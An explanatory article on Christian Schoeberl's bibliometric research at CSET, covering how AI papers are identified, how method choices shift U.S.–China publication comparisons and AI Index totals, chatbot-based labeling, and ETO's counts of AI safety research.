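# Christian Schoeberl's work on measuring AI research at CSET

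## Schoeberl, CSET and the data behind the studies

Christian Schoeberl is a data analyst who studied AI research, and the money behind it, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University. His main contribution is in bibliometrics, the study of research through data about publications, such as their number, authors, affiliations and citations. It concerns how to decide which papers count as AI, a decision that has to be made before compiling any statistics about AI research. The field has no agreed boundary, and a paper that uses machine learning to forecast floods may or may not belong to it. Schoeberl and his co-authors showed that the figures for countries and languages change depending on the rule used to select papers.

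Schoeberl earned a master's degree in public policy data analysis at Carnegie Mellon University before joining CSET. The earliest items on CSET's list of his work date from 2022, and in July 2023 his title was still Data Research Analyst. He was a "former" analyst by November 2025, when his name appeared on a CSET report about drones. In its biography of him, CSET writes that he "was a Senior Data Research Analyst" but doesn't include his departure date or any later job.

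### His publications

The two central papers are about method. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) compared four ways of finding AI papers. *AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024), for which Autumn Toney wrote as Toney-Wails, tested whether chatbots could do the labeling that experts usually do. In *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) used CSET's publication data to spot promising research.

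Other work is less closely related to counting papers. *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* (Narayanan and Schoeberl, 2023) sorts more than 40 frameworks by the team that would use them (development and production, or governance) and by whether they focus on a system's components, lifecycle stages or characteristics. The matrix lets an organization with little experience of responsible AI choose a framework without first comparing dozens of them.

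The most recent item is *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market*, in which Miller, Bresnick and colleagues (2025) assigned 456 drone models to the Pentagon's five size groups and found only 33 in the two heaviest. They also looked up 187 American drone makers in PitchBook, a database of private investment, and matched 123. The unmatched makers tended to be smaller or younger, so the financial results cover the more established part of the industry. Paper counts have the same problem, because the papers missing from a database are rarely a random sample of all papers.

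| Date | Publication | Co-authors | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* | Mina Narayanan | Which framework suits which team? |
| July 2023 | *Identifying AI Research* | Autumn Toney, James Dunham | How much does the choice of method change which papers count as AI? |
| March 2024 | *AI on AI* | Autumn Toney-Wails, James Dunham | Can chatbots label AI papers as experts do? |
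| December 2024 | *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* | Emelia Probasco | How can planners find promising research in large datasets? |
| November 2025 | *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market* | Kyle Miller, Sam Bresnick, Jacob Feldgoise | What do drone makers sell in the United States, and who finances the American ones? |

CSET also lists under his name a data brief on more than 200,000 federal grants for AI research, a February 2025 report on how researchers evaluate explainable AI, and a brief on competition in the AI market. The competition brief argues that the United States will keep its technological lead only if policymakers promote competition and stop industry leaders from using their power in harmful ways.

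The rest of the list is mostly "data snapshots", short pieces that show what one of CSET's datasets can be used for. The oldest series, from 2022, is about GitHub, the platform where programmers store and share code. Schoeberl wrote the first installment alone. CSET had collected the code repositories that scholarly papers cite, and its *Tech Proliferation* used changes in a repository before and after publication to follow how a piece of research spread. Another installment, CSET's *Popularity != Public Implementation* (2022), found that Microsoft led AI repositories in "stars", which work roughly as bookmarks, but that developers relied more on code from Explosion, a much less famous organization.

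Later series also use records to study government and business. One uses contract data from the firm Govini to follow emerging technologies through federal procurement, a second explores U.S. export control data, and a third tracks the cloud computing investments of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. His list also includes one part of a three-part series on patents. For that series, CSET reduced 130 million patent documents to 70 million families, each covering a single invention, and grouped the families into 116,370 clusters by their citations, text and patent office labels.

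The list contains no brief on the size of AI safety research, none on the AI workforce and none devoted to comparing U.S. and Chinese research output. CSET has published on all three subjects, so a reader could easily credit him with that work. His connection to the AI safety counts is indirect. The counts start from papers that a classifier has already marked as AI, and Schoeberl helped develop CSET's classifiers. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, by colleagues at CSET, cites his 2023 study for the center's topic labels, and an open dataset that CSET (2026) released in May lists the study among its related documents.

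### Why a policy institute counts papers

CSET is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service and describes its task as giving decision-makers "data-driven analysis on the security implications of emerging technologies". These decision-makers want to know whether another country's research is catching up, who works with whom, and what public money supports. Publications offer evidence on all three questions because a paper usually gives its date, its authors' names and institutions, and references to earlier work. Schoeberl and colleagues write that analysts have used publications to measure international collaboration, describe a country's research ecosystem and examine funding portfolios.

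CSET makes much of this material public through the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), its initiative for publishing data tools. These tools include the Research Almanac, which gives publication counts by topic, and the Map of Science, which displays groups of related papers as points on a plane.

A count of AI papers measures only published research. Companies and armed forces may never publish their work, and ETO cannot know how much unpublished work exists. A country whose laboratories publish little will therefore look weaker than it is.

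### The merged corpus

Nearly all the studies use CSET's Merged Academic Corpus, a deduplicated collection of scholarly publications from several databases. According to ETO's *Documentation* of the corpus, it holds more than 280 million articles, including working papers and preprints. CSET cannot release the raw corpus because some of the data is commercially licensed.

Merging databases creates duplicates, and duplicates inflate counts. CSET first strips each title and abstract of accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces, so that small differences in formatting do not matter. It sets aside records whose title, abstract or DOI (the standard identifier of a publication) occurs more than ten times, since these tend to be generic entries that cause false matches. It then treats two remaining records as the same article if any one of these conditions holds:

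- They agree on at least two of four items: title, abstract, list of references and DOI.
- They agree on one of those four items and also on either the year or the authors' last names.
- They share a year, and the fingerprints that a program computes from their titles and abstracts differ in at most two places.

If a paper appears as a preprint in 2017 and at a conference in 2018, the DOI and year differ, but the title and authors' last names match, so the second condition joins the two records. The merged article takes the earlier year and the later version's title. CSET chose these rules after testing variants on hand-checked pairs of records. The rules work less well on records with little metadata. If one database has a paper's title in Chinese and another has it in English, the two records can be matched only on their remaining metadata.

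Gaps in the records matter just as much when sorting papers by subject. Only 41% of the articles have an English abstract, and 51% have no abstract at all, so a program that judges papers by title and abstract often has only a title, or less, to use. Data for the two most recent years may also be materially incomplete, so an apparent dip at the end of a chart can be due to delays in adding papers to the databases.

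For their 2023 comparison, Schoeberl and colleagues narrowed the corpus to about 72.6 million publications from 2010 onward that had at least one citation link to another publication. English appeared in the title or abstract of 85% of them and Chinese in 21%, with some papers counting toward both. The authors' country was unknown for 23%.

The corpus behind those numbers has since changed. In 2023 it combined six sources: Dimensions, Web of Science, Microsoft Academic Graph, China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the preprint repository arXiv, and Papers with Code. ETO now lists five: The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that dropping Web of Science alone removed about 7% of the publications, but that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields. In the same update, ETO rebuilt the data on authors' institutions,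 which added more than 3.5 million links between papers and countries. Some publication counts fell because the new method also removed wrong affiliations.

ETO warns that its corpus misses many Chinese papers because they appear only in China-based journals that its sources do not cover. It adds that earlier versions covered these papers better, before organizations outside China lost access. A difference between a Chinese total from 2023 and one from the present corpus therefore need not reflect any change in what Chinese researchers wrote.

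ETO credits almost the whole CSET data team for the corpus. It credits Schoeberl, like Dunham, with "article classifier development," which means building the models that identify papers on a given subject.

### How citations produce research clusters

Labels such as "computer vision" come from outside the papers. CSET also groups papers by the links among them, and during the period of Schoeberl's studies it used only citations as links. The papers in each group, called a research cluster, cite one another more than they cite papers in other clusters. Researchers who study tree frogs tend to cite earlier work on tree frogs, so a cluster often corresponds to a topic, although nobody has specified the topic in advance. A cluster may also reflect a shared method, a common language or a circle of colleagues, and it need not match any traditional field.

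The grouping relies on modularity, which is high when links fall mostly inside clusters and seldom run between them. The Leiden algorithm tries many groupings and keeps the one with the highest modularity. Because it starts from random choices, two runs can place the same paper in different clusters. According to ETO's *Documentation* of the clusters, to reduce this inconsistency CSET leaves out papers with too few links, runs the algorithm five times, and discards any citation whose two papers share a cluster in fewer than three of the runs. It then clusters the remaining network again, dissolves every cluster with fewer than 50 papers, and adds each leftover paper to the cluster it is most strongly connected to.

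ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* acknowledges that some of the old clusters held articles on very different topics simply because one had cited another. Since December 2025, CSET has therefore combined citations with the similarity of titles and abstracts. The nearly 92,000 new clusters do not correspond one-to-one to the old ones, so the papers in a cluster from one of Schoeberl's studies may now be spread across several. The map had more than 120,000 clusters when Schoeberl and his co-authors used it for their 2023 report, and CSET's *Map of Science* (2023) lists just over 85,000 after an update that December.

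### Precision, recall and F1

A method based on keywords, a trained model or clusters can select papers that do not belong to the field, and it can miss papers that do. Precision is the share of selected papers that belong to the field, and recall is the share of the field's papers that the method selects.

Suppose a field consists of 160 papers. A method selects 100 papers, and 80 of them belong to the field. Its precision is 80/100, or 80%, and its recall is 80/160, or 50%. The usual single score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, where P stands for precision and R for recall:

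F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62

An ordinary average would give 65%. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two figures, so a method can't score well just by selecting everything. If the 160 papers are in a collection of 1,000, selecting all 1,000 gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 16%. The ordinary average of those figures is 58%, while F1 is about 28%.

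A correct total is weak evidence that a method selects the right papers. The number of papers it selects, divided by the true size of the field, equals recall divided by precision (in the example, 100/160 = 0.5/0.8). The total is therefore exactly right whenever precision and recall are equal, even if both are 50% and half of the selected papers are wrong.

A good F1 score also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between countries. Suppose half of the 160 papers come from country A and half from country B, and the 80 correct finds are 50 papers from A and 30 from B. Country A would then seem to produce 62.5% of the field, although its real share is 50%, and the F1 score for the whole set would not reveal the error. To detect it, an analyst needs papers from both countries whose true status is already known. The merged corpus has no expert labels for AI, so Schoeberl and colleagues could calculate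 precision and recall only on smaller collections that had their own labels.

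## Four ways to find AI papers, and what they do to U.S.–China comparisons

In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl and colleagues compared four methods that analysts at CSET and elsewhere had used to find papers on AI and machine learning. They ran all four on the same 72.6 million publications and then on two smaller collections where they knew, or could assume, which papers were about AI.

### How each method selects a paper

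Keyword search is the simplest method. A paper counts as AI if its title or abstract contains any of 104 English or 35 Chinese terms, such as "neural network" or "speech recognition". CSET built the lists by hand in 2019 and 2020. Its analysts searched for seed terms such as "machine learning", looked at which other terms occurred in the same papers, and kept those that tended to appear in relevant work.

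The lists have some weaknesses. They include "associative learning" and "spatial learning," though psychologists use these terms for the behavior of people and animals. They omit "transformer" and "language model," so a paper about a chatbot counts only if it uses a listed phrase. CSET developed the English and Chinese lists separately, so their terms differ. The Chinese list has a term for human–computer interaction that the English list lacks, while "image processing" appears only in English.

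A keyword list's accuracy also depends on when the papers were written. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, tested an earlier list of 100 terms against arXiv's subject labels. The F1 score was 0.61 for papers from 2019, the year they wrote the list, and fell steadily for older papers. If such a list misses a larger share of old papers than new ones, it will exaggerate the field's growth.

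The second method uses "fields of study", a system of categories from Microsoft Academic Graph that CSET rebuilt after that database closed in 2021. A program turns the Wikipedia article on a field, together with the academic sources it cites, into a list of numbers, or vector. It does the same with a paper's title and abstract. The similarity between paper p and field f is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

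similarity(p, f) = (p · f) / (|p| |f|)

A paper counts as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning is among its three highest-scoring subfields. Only the ranking matters, so a paper on image recognition is excluded if computer vision, pattern recognition and computer graphics all score higher than both. For papers without English text, CSET averages the scores of the papers they cite and the papers that cite them, but this gives a score to only one in five papers without English text.

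Schoeberl and colleagues trained the arXiv classifier on existing subject tags, which authors choose when they post a paper and volunteer editors correct. They counted six of arXiv's 40 computer science categories as AI: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems, and robotics. They then fine-tuned SPECTER, a language model already trained on scientific papers, to distinguish papers with at least one of these tags from all others. Retraining on newer papers updates the definition of AI without new labeling by CSET.

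arXiv's "artificial intelligence" category alone would not have been enough, because it excludes the other five subjects. But any list of categories leaves some out. In the 2010–2019 data that Dunham and colleagues used, only 42% of the papers filed mainly under information retrieval also had one of the six AI tags. The other 58% would count as examples of non-AI research.

The last method uses CSET's research clusters. Schoeberl and colleagues identified AI papers in each cluster using an older arXiv classifier, from 2019, for English-language papers and keyword results for Chinese-language ones. If a majority of a cluster's papers were flagged as AI, they counted every paper in it, including the unflagged ones; otherwise they counted none. The method can pick up papers in any language through their citations, but it misses AI papers in clusters mostly about something else, such as crop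 disease.

### Three tests

| Method | Papers selected in merged corpus | Recall, top conferences | Precision, arXiv | Recall, arXiv | F1, arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2,489,773 | 50% | 79% | 62% | 69% |
| Fields of study | 2,719,355 | 44% | 80% | 64% | 71% |
| Research clusters | 1,733,379 | 76% | 89% | 72% | 80% |
| arXiv classifier | 2,711,210 | 81% | 89% | 87% | 88% |

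The merged corpus has no expert labels, so the team could only measure how far the methods agree on it, and they agree poorly. About 5 million papers were AI according to at least one method, 2.6 million according to two or more, and only about 595,000 according to all four. The totals for fields of study and the arXiv classifier differ by only about 8,000 papers, yet only 56% of the papers that either method selected were also selected by the other.

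For the second test, Schoeberl and colleagues collected 88,305 papers from 13 leading conferences and treated all of them as AI, so the test measures only recall. The classifier missed 19% of them, partly because its training data defined AI differently. For example, the test included the leading conference on information retrieval, a subject that the training data mostly puts outside AI. Some misses are hard to call mistakes, such as "Traveling the Silk Road", a World Wide Web conference paper about an anonymous online marketplace. The classifier also missed a 2014 paper on selection bias in statistical inference, which came from one of the main AI conferences and is more plausibly AI. Differing definitions explain less of what keyword search missed, since it found only half the papers even though its list contains the phrase "information retrieval".

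The third test used arXiv's own labels. The team set aside 234,353 papers to evaluate the classifier, of which 37,136 had an AI tag. The classifier found about 32,300 of these and missed about 4,800 (87% recall). It also wrongly selected about 4,000 other papers (89% precision).

### How far to trust the classifier

Schoeberl and colleagues recommend the classifier for English text and keyword search for Chinese text, "favoring performance over methodological consistency". The recommendation is reasonable for English because the classifier had the highest recall in both tests, no method had higher precision, and it is easier to maintain than a list of terms.

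But the classifier's lead is probably smaller than the scores suggest. The arXiv test papers were new to it, but they came from the same website as its training papers and had the same kind of labels. Keyword search and fields of study were scored against a definition they weren't designed to match. The clusters had a partial advantage because the 2019 classifier had also been trained on arXiv papers. The team acknowledges that many of the conference papers were in the classifier's training data, so they aren't an independent check either.

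The 89% precision also may not hold outside arXiv. About 16% of the test papers were about AI, and the classifier wrongly selected about 2% of the rest. The merged corpus contains roughly 60 million English-language papers that are not about AI. At that rate, the classifier would wrongly select about 1.2 million of them, more than 40% of everything it selected. The real rate is probably lower, because a paper on medieval history is easier to rule out than one on statistics, but Schoeberl and colleagues could not measure it without labels.

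Dunham and colleagues tested their earlier models outside arXiv, on papers in Web of Science. Their model for the "artificial intelligence" category flagged 96% of the articles in the *Journal of AI Research*. This is good evidence of recall, but a test on an AI journal doesn't measure how often the model misclassifies papers in other fields, such as medicine.

The recommendation is weakest for Chinese text. The classifier works only on English, and the team did not test the Chinese keywords on Chinese papers. Suppose the Chinese keywords perform as the English ones did on arXiv, and that there are 1,000 AI papers in each language. The classifier would select about 980 English papers (870 correct ones, divided by a precision of 0.89), and the keywords would select about 785 Chinese ones. Chinese-language research would look a fifth smaller than English-language research, even though the two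 were equal. Schoeberl and colleagues advise carefully reviewing the Chinese results by hand.

### The same papers, different ratios

| Method | Papers with a Chinese affiliation | Papers with a U.S. affiliation | Chinese papers per U.S. paper | China's lead, in papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 44% | 13% | 3.4 | about 770,000 |
| Fields of study | 41% | 13% | 3.2 | about 760,000 |
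| arXiv classifier | 38% | 14% | 2.7 | about 650,000 |
| Research clusters | 35% | 13% | 2.7 | about 380,000 |

The shares come from Schoeberl and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them. China leads under every method, but its lead in papers is twice as large with keywords as with clusters. Rounding can't explain the difference in the ratios, because however the percentages were rounded, the keyword ratio is at least 3.2 and the classifier's is at most 2.9.

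The method also affects whether China seems to specialize in AI. Across all subjects, 39% of papers in the corpus have a Chinese affiliation. China's share of AI papers is higher than that when they are identified by keyword search or fields of study, and lower when they are identified by the classifier or the clusters.

Papers written only in Chinese, which keyword search can find and the classifier can't, account for less than half of the gap between the two methods' estimates of China's share. Only about 4% of the keyword results have no English title or abstract. If all of those papers came from China, removing them would lower the keyword estimate from 44% to about 42%, still well above the classifier's 38%. The rest of the gap must come from papers with English text that one method selects and the other doesn't.

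All of these figures also depend on which databases are in the corpus. In 2023 it included China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large Chinese database. CNKI was no longer among the six sources when CSET described the corpus in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* in December 2024. The same four methods would probably find fewer Chinese papers in the later corpus, given ETO's warning about its coverage of China-based journals.

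### Why the AI Index halved its count

The AI Index, a widely used annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), shows how such changes affect public statistics. CSET supplied its publication data in both 2023 and 2024. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* gives a worldwide total of 496,010 AI papers for 2021, while the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* gives 242,290 for 2022.

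The later report puts growth in AI papers from 2021 to 2022 at 1.1%, so its lower total does not reflect a fall in research. That growth rate implies about 240,000 papers for 2021, less than half the earlier report's figure for that year. The figure for 2010 also fell, from about 200,000 to about 88,000. Stanford HAI said in a footnote that the numbers "differ slightly" from the previous edition's.

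CSET had changed several things at once:

- It dropped CNKI and another large database, Dimensions, and added OpenAlex, The Lens and Semantic Scholar.
- It replaced the 2019 classifier with the one from *Identifying AI Research*.
- It apparently stopped counting papers that have only Chinese text. The 2023 total includes Chinese-language papers found by keyword. The 2024 appendix describes an English-language count, although the main text still mentions both languages.

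Stanford HAI does not separate these effects, but the new classifier is unlikely to explain the whole change. Judging by the two classifiers' scores on arXiv, the new one would select only 4 or 5% fewer papers than the old one in a similar collection. The difference could be larger in a broader corpus, where there are many more chances to select a paper wrongly. But a stricter classifier is unlikely to remove nearly all the theses, which fell from 29,880 in the last year of the 2023 report to about 700 dissertations in the last year of the next report. A change in the databases, or in how they label document types, is a more likely cause of this drop.

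The revision also changed the trend in AI conference papers. In the 2023 edition, their number peaked in 2019 and had fallen 20% by 2021. In the 2024 edition, it rose 39% between 2020 and 2021.

The AI Index used the classifier only briefly. For the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), Stanford HAI stopped using outside providers for these counts and classified the papers itself. It takes English-language papers from OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, keeps those that OpenAlex labels as computer science, and applies the CSO Classifier, which matches titles and abstracts to a list of 15,000 computing topics. Stanford HAI acknowledges that this method may miss AI research in other fields, such as the social sciences. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also uses OpenAlex and the CSO Classifier.

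| Edition | Latest year | AI papers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2023 | 2021 | 496,010 | 39.8% of journal papers, 26.2% of conference papers | 10.0% of journal papers, 17.2% of conference papers |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | 2022 | 242,290 | no share given | no share given |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | 2023 | 242,740 | 23.2% | 9.2% |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 | 2024 | 257,890 | 17.8% | 7.3% |

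The column's totals for 2022 and 2023 match only because the method changed while the field grew. The 2025 edition reports growth of 19.7% in 2023, which implies about 203,000 papers for 2022, some 40,000 fewer than the 2024 edition has for that year. ETO now publishes the CSET classifier's labels for papers in OpenAlex, so an analyst could run both classifiers on the same papers and see how much of the difference comes from the classifiers.

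China's apparent decline from 23.2% to 17.8% is just as misleading. Over the same year, the share of papers whose country was unknown rose from 20.7% to 39.3%, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the available metadata. Among papers with a known country, China's share was 29.2% in both years, and the U.S. share rose from 11.6% to 12.0%. These adjusted shares show no Chinese decline, though they are correct only if the papers without a known country are spread across countries in the same proportions as the rest.

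### Volume and quality

Every paper counts the same in these totals, whether it introduces a new technique or goes unread. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* warns against treating research output as a measure of innovation or technological leadership. CSET also looks at patents, investment, companies' capabilities and market shares before drawing conclusions about a country's position.

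Citations are a rough guide to influence, and they make China's lead look smaller. In Stanford HAI's data for 2023, China had 2.5 times as many AI papers as the United States but only 1.7 times as many citations. Among that year's 100 most-cited papers, 50 had a U.S. affiliation and 34 a Chinese one. A year later the counts were closer, at 46 and 41. Citations take time to build up, so these lists can still change.

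CSET used a wider definition of "highly cited," the top tenth of AI papers by citations, and got a different result, with China overtaking the United States in 2016. In 2021, 28% of the highly cited U.S. papers and about 17% of the Chinese ones were U.S.–China collaborations. CSET gives each country full credit for a joint paper. Under fractional counting, a paper with three authors in China and one in the United States would instead add 0.75 to China's total and 0.25 to the U.S. total.

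In the same article, CSET compared its results with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that tracks critical technologies. Both looked at highly cited papers from 2018 to 2022. CSET found the United States ahead in machine learning and natural language processing. ASPI found China ahead in machine learning and the two countries about level in natural language processing. CSET used its merged corpus, fields of study and full credit, while ASPI used Web of Science, keyword search and fractional credit. They also defined "highly cited" relative to different sets of papers. Because the methods differed in all four ways, the comparison can't show which difference changed the rankings.

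## Labeling papers with GPT and counting AI safety research

The arXiv classifier could learn from tags that authors had put on their own papers, but many fields have no such tags. The leading repositories have no category for AI safety, for example, and paying experts to label thousands of abstracts is slow and expensive. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could do the labeling instead. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI has since replaced both with much stronger models, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the problem of how to check a chatbot's labels remains.

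### Nine prompts

The team gave each model a paper's title and abstract and asked for a label, "AI" or "Non-AI", and a number between 0 and 1. They wrote nine prompts by combining three personas (a reader, a researcher and a subject-matter expert) with three sets of instructions. The shortest set asked only for the label and the number. The second told the model that some papers might be scientific or technical without quite being AI, and to choose "AI" only if it was confident. The third added that the model should otherwise choose "Non-AI" and use the number to indicate its doubt.

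GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled 5,000 arXiv papers. GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much, so it labeled only 2,500. The team then compared the labels with arXiv's tags.

| Instructions | Accuracy, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Accuracy, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Label the paper | 76–79% | 91% |
| Choose "AI" only if confident | 91% | 92–94% |
| Otherwise choose "Non-AI" and express the doubt in the number | 92% | 92–94% |

The ranges show the effect of the persona, which was at most three points. Telling GPT-3.5-Turbo how to treat borderline papers raised its accuracy by about 14 points.

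Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is easy to score well on here because only about 16% of the papers in the team's arXiv collection are about AI. If the sample had the same mix, a program that labeled every paper "Non-AI" would have scored 84%, better than GPT-3.5-Turbo with the shortest instructions. The model must have been labeling too many papers as AI, which would explain why a warning against doing so helped so much.

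GPT-4's best score was 94%, and a classifier trained on arXiv's tags scored 96%. GPT-4 mislabeled about 6% of non-AI papers, which outnumbered AI papers about five to one. As a result, roughly a quarter of its AI labels would have been wrong, compared with 11% for the arXiv classifier.

The scores that came with the labels were less useful. Most were either 0.95 or 0.2, so an analyst could not use them to tighten the selection gradually. GPT-4 typically gave 0.95 even to papers it correctly labeled "Non-AI", apparently scoring its confidence in the label rather than the paper's relevance to AI. This may be because some prompts called for a confidence score and others for a relevance score.

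Toney-Wails and colleagues also worried that GPT-4's training data might have included the correct labels, since arXiv is public and nobody outside OpenAI knew what the data contained. GPT-4 correctly labeled 99% of machine learning papers and 98% of those in arXiv's "artificial intelligence" category, but only 84% of robotics papers. The team suspected that memorization might explain the highest scores. They did not test this, which they could have done by using only papers posted after the model's training ended.

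### A classifier trained on GPT's labels

About 115 million papers in OpenAlex met the team's criteria, far too many to send to a chatbot at the time. The team had GPT label a sample of about 76,000 and used those labels to train the same kind of model as the arXiv classifier. The new model could then process the rest cheaply.

The new training data came from all of science, and GPT labeled only 2.4% of it as AI. The non-AI papers on arXiv come mostly from nearby subjects such as physics and statistics. A model trained on the OpenAlex sample is therefore trained more to distinguish AI from medicine than from statistics, and it may select too many computational papers that aren't about AI.

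The team then ran the classifiers on about 50,800 papers from 13 top conferences. The classifier trained on GPT's labels identified 82% as AI, compared with 73% for the one trained on arXiv's tags and 48% for one trained on OpenAlex's automatic subject labels. Every paper in the set counts as AI, so the higher accuracy that Toney-Wails and colleagues report is just higher recall, as in the 2023 conference test, and a classifier that labels papers as AI more readily will score higher.

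Some of the gain seems to come from labeling papers as AI too loosely. Excluding a conference with only 64 papers in the set, the gain was largest at the main information retrieval conference, where the share of papers identified as AI rose from 21% to 59%, and many of those papers are only arguably AI. The share rose by only one percentage point at AAAI, one of the two most explicitly AI-focused conferences. But more than two-fifths of the additional papers came from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and few people would dispute that those papers are AI. GPT's labels probably fixed a real weakness in the arXiv-trained classifier but reduced its precision by an amount this test can't measure.

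The only evidence on precision comes from 11,456 papers that the team had held back from the GPT-labeled sample. The classifier found 92% of the 276 AI papers among them, with a precision of 70%. GPT had supplied the labels for this test too, so the scores measure how well the classifier imitates GPT. Thirty percent of the papers it selected were ones that GPT had rejected. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 92% for this test, but its precision and recall imply about 99%, so the 92% is probably a slip.)

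The conference scores also depend on which papers are in the set. In the 2023 study, an arXiv-trained classifier of the same type found 81% of a larger set of conference papers. That is eight points above the 73%, a difference almost as large as the gain from GPT's labels. The 82% is comparable with the 73% because both classifiers judged the same papers, but not with the 81% from 2023.

### From experiment to routine use

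By December 2024, CSET was using a language model to produce labels for its regular data. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, which Schoeberl did not co-author, CSET used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find papers on the development of large language models and on chip design and fabrication. CSET used one prompt to have the model summarize each paper's purpose, problem and methods in one sentence, and a second to have it classify the paper from that summary.

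CSET checked the results against random samples that its staff had labeled by hand. Precision was 88% and recall 100% for language models, compared with 86% and 73% for chips. These samples are a better test than the conference papers because they also include papers outside the field.

To save work, CSET runs Gemini only on papers that have passed an earlier filter. According to ETO, a paper can count as language model research only if the AI classifier has already selected it. Gemini therefore cannot recover papers that the classifier missed. If the test sample came from the filtered papers, the 100% recall does not account for those missed papers.

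### ETO's counts of AI safety research

ETO's newest counts are on the *AI safety* page of its Research Almanac, which covers English-language papers from 2019 to 2024. Authors at U.S. organizations contributed to 11,829 of the AI safety papers (21%) and authors at Chinese organizations to 6,772 (12%). These shares imply a total of about 56,000. U.S. output grew by 66% over the period (about 11% a year) and Chinese output by 365% (about 36% a year). U.S. papers averaged 48 citations and Chinese papers 36.

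Only a small share of AI research concerns safety. In ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026), nearly 200,000 papers on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of English-language AI research. That implies a total of about 2 million AI papers, of which safety papers would be just under 3%. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety papers for the previous edition, which covers 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. Safety research grew by 312% over that period, or about 33% a year. The 2% and 3% figures are too rough to show that safety's share has risen.

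ETO deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, as work that aims to ensure that AI systems do what they are meant to do, "with minimal adverse side effects", under real-world conditions. The definition includes research on robustness, explainability, bias, alignment with human values, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It usually excludes research agendas, most work on privacy, philosophical arguments about what fairness is, and studies of how AI might eventually destabilize governments. A method for explaining a hospital's diagnostic model would count, but an agenda for preventing AI systems from deceiving their developers probably would not.

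Some people use "AI safety" mainly for existential risks. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that widening the term to include problems such as bias has drawn both criticism and praise. ETO's total includes a good deal of work that falls outside the narrower meaning.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a narrower definition that puts fairness, truthfulness and much of explainability in separate classes. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019 and labeled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as safety research. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2019 figure is based on nine safety papers. The share for 2019 to 2024 was 1.9%, which is similar to ETO's estimates, but it covers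 a different kind of research and a much more selective set of papers. The post includes the model's reasoning for every paper but doesn't report precision or recall against human labels.

### Why the U.S. share fell

| Period | Safety papers | U.S. share | Chinese share | U.S. papers per Chinese paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 3.3 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 2.5 |
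| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 1.7 |

The first row comes from *The state of global AI safety research*, ETO's first analysis of the subject. The U.S. share has since fallen by almost half, but much of that drop is probably an artifact of the data.

The total rose by about 15,000 papers between the first two editions. At most about 6,000 of these had U.S., Chinese or European authors. The rest had authors from elsewhere or authors whose country ETO did not know. ETO includes papers without affiliation data in its totals but may leave them out of the country figures, so a rise in such papers could lower every country's share.

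Research trends alone can't explain the next change. The shares imply about 13,500 U.S. papers for 2018–2023, but the newest edition has only 11,829 for 2019–2024. That edition replaced 2018 with 2024, when the United States published more, so the count should have risen. Between the two editions, ETO dropped Web of Science and rebuilt its affiliation data, which lowered some counts. The top three organizations also changed, from Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford to Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

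Part of the shift is probably real. The ratio of U.S. to Chinese papers has also fallen, and missing affiliations would not change that ratio if they affected both countries equally. The newest edition applies one method to all six years and shows Chinese output growing much faster than U.S. output.

### Why small fields are hard to count

To build the classifier, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each one as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them using the same definition, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time.

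The team then wrote 83 simple rules, most based on keywords, and kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%. They used the rules to give provisional labels to a larger set that included 15,000 unread AI papers, then trained a statistical model on those labels. The model had 73% precision and 80% recall on hand-labeled papers set aside for checking.

As with the arXiv classifier, these scores may not hold in a broader collection, and safety papers are much rarer in AI research as a whole. Suppose there are 1,000,000 AI papers and 20,000 of them are about safety. A classifier finds 90% of the safety papers and wrongly selects only 2% of the others:

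- correct selections: 0.90 × 20,000 = 18,000
- wrong selections: 0.02 × 980,000 = 19,600

More than half of the papers the classifier selects are not about AI safety, and the total of 37,600 is almost twice the true size of the field. To reach a precision of 73%, the classifier could select no more than about 0.7% of the papers on other topics.

The same error can make safety research appear to grow when it hasn't. If AI research doubles to 2,000,000 papers while safety research stays at 20,000, the classifier will select 57,600 papers, an apparent increase of 53%.

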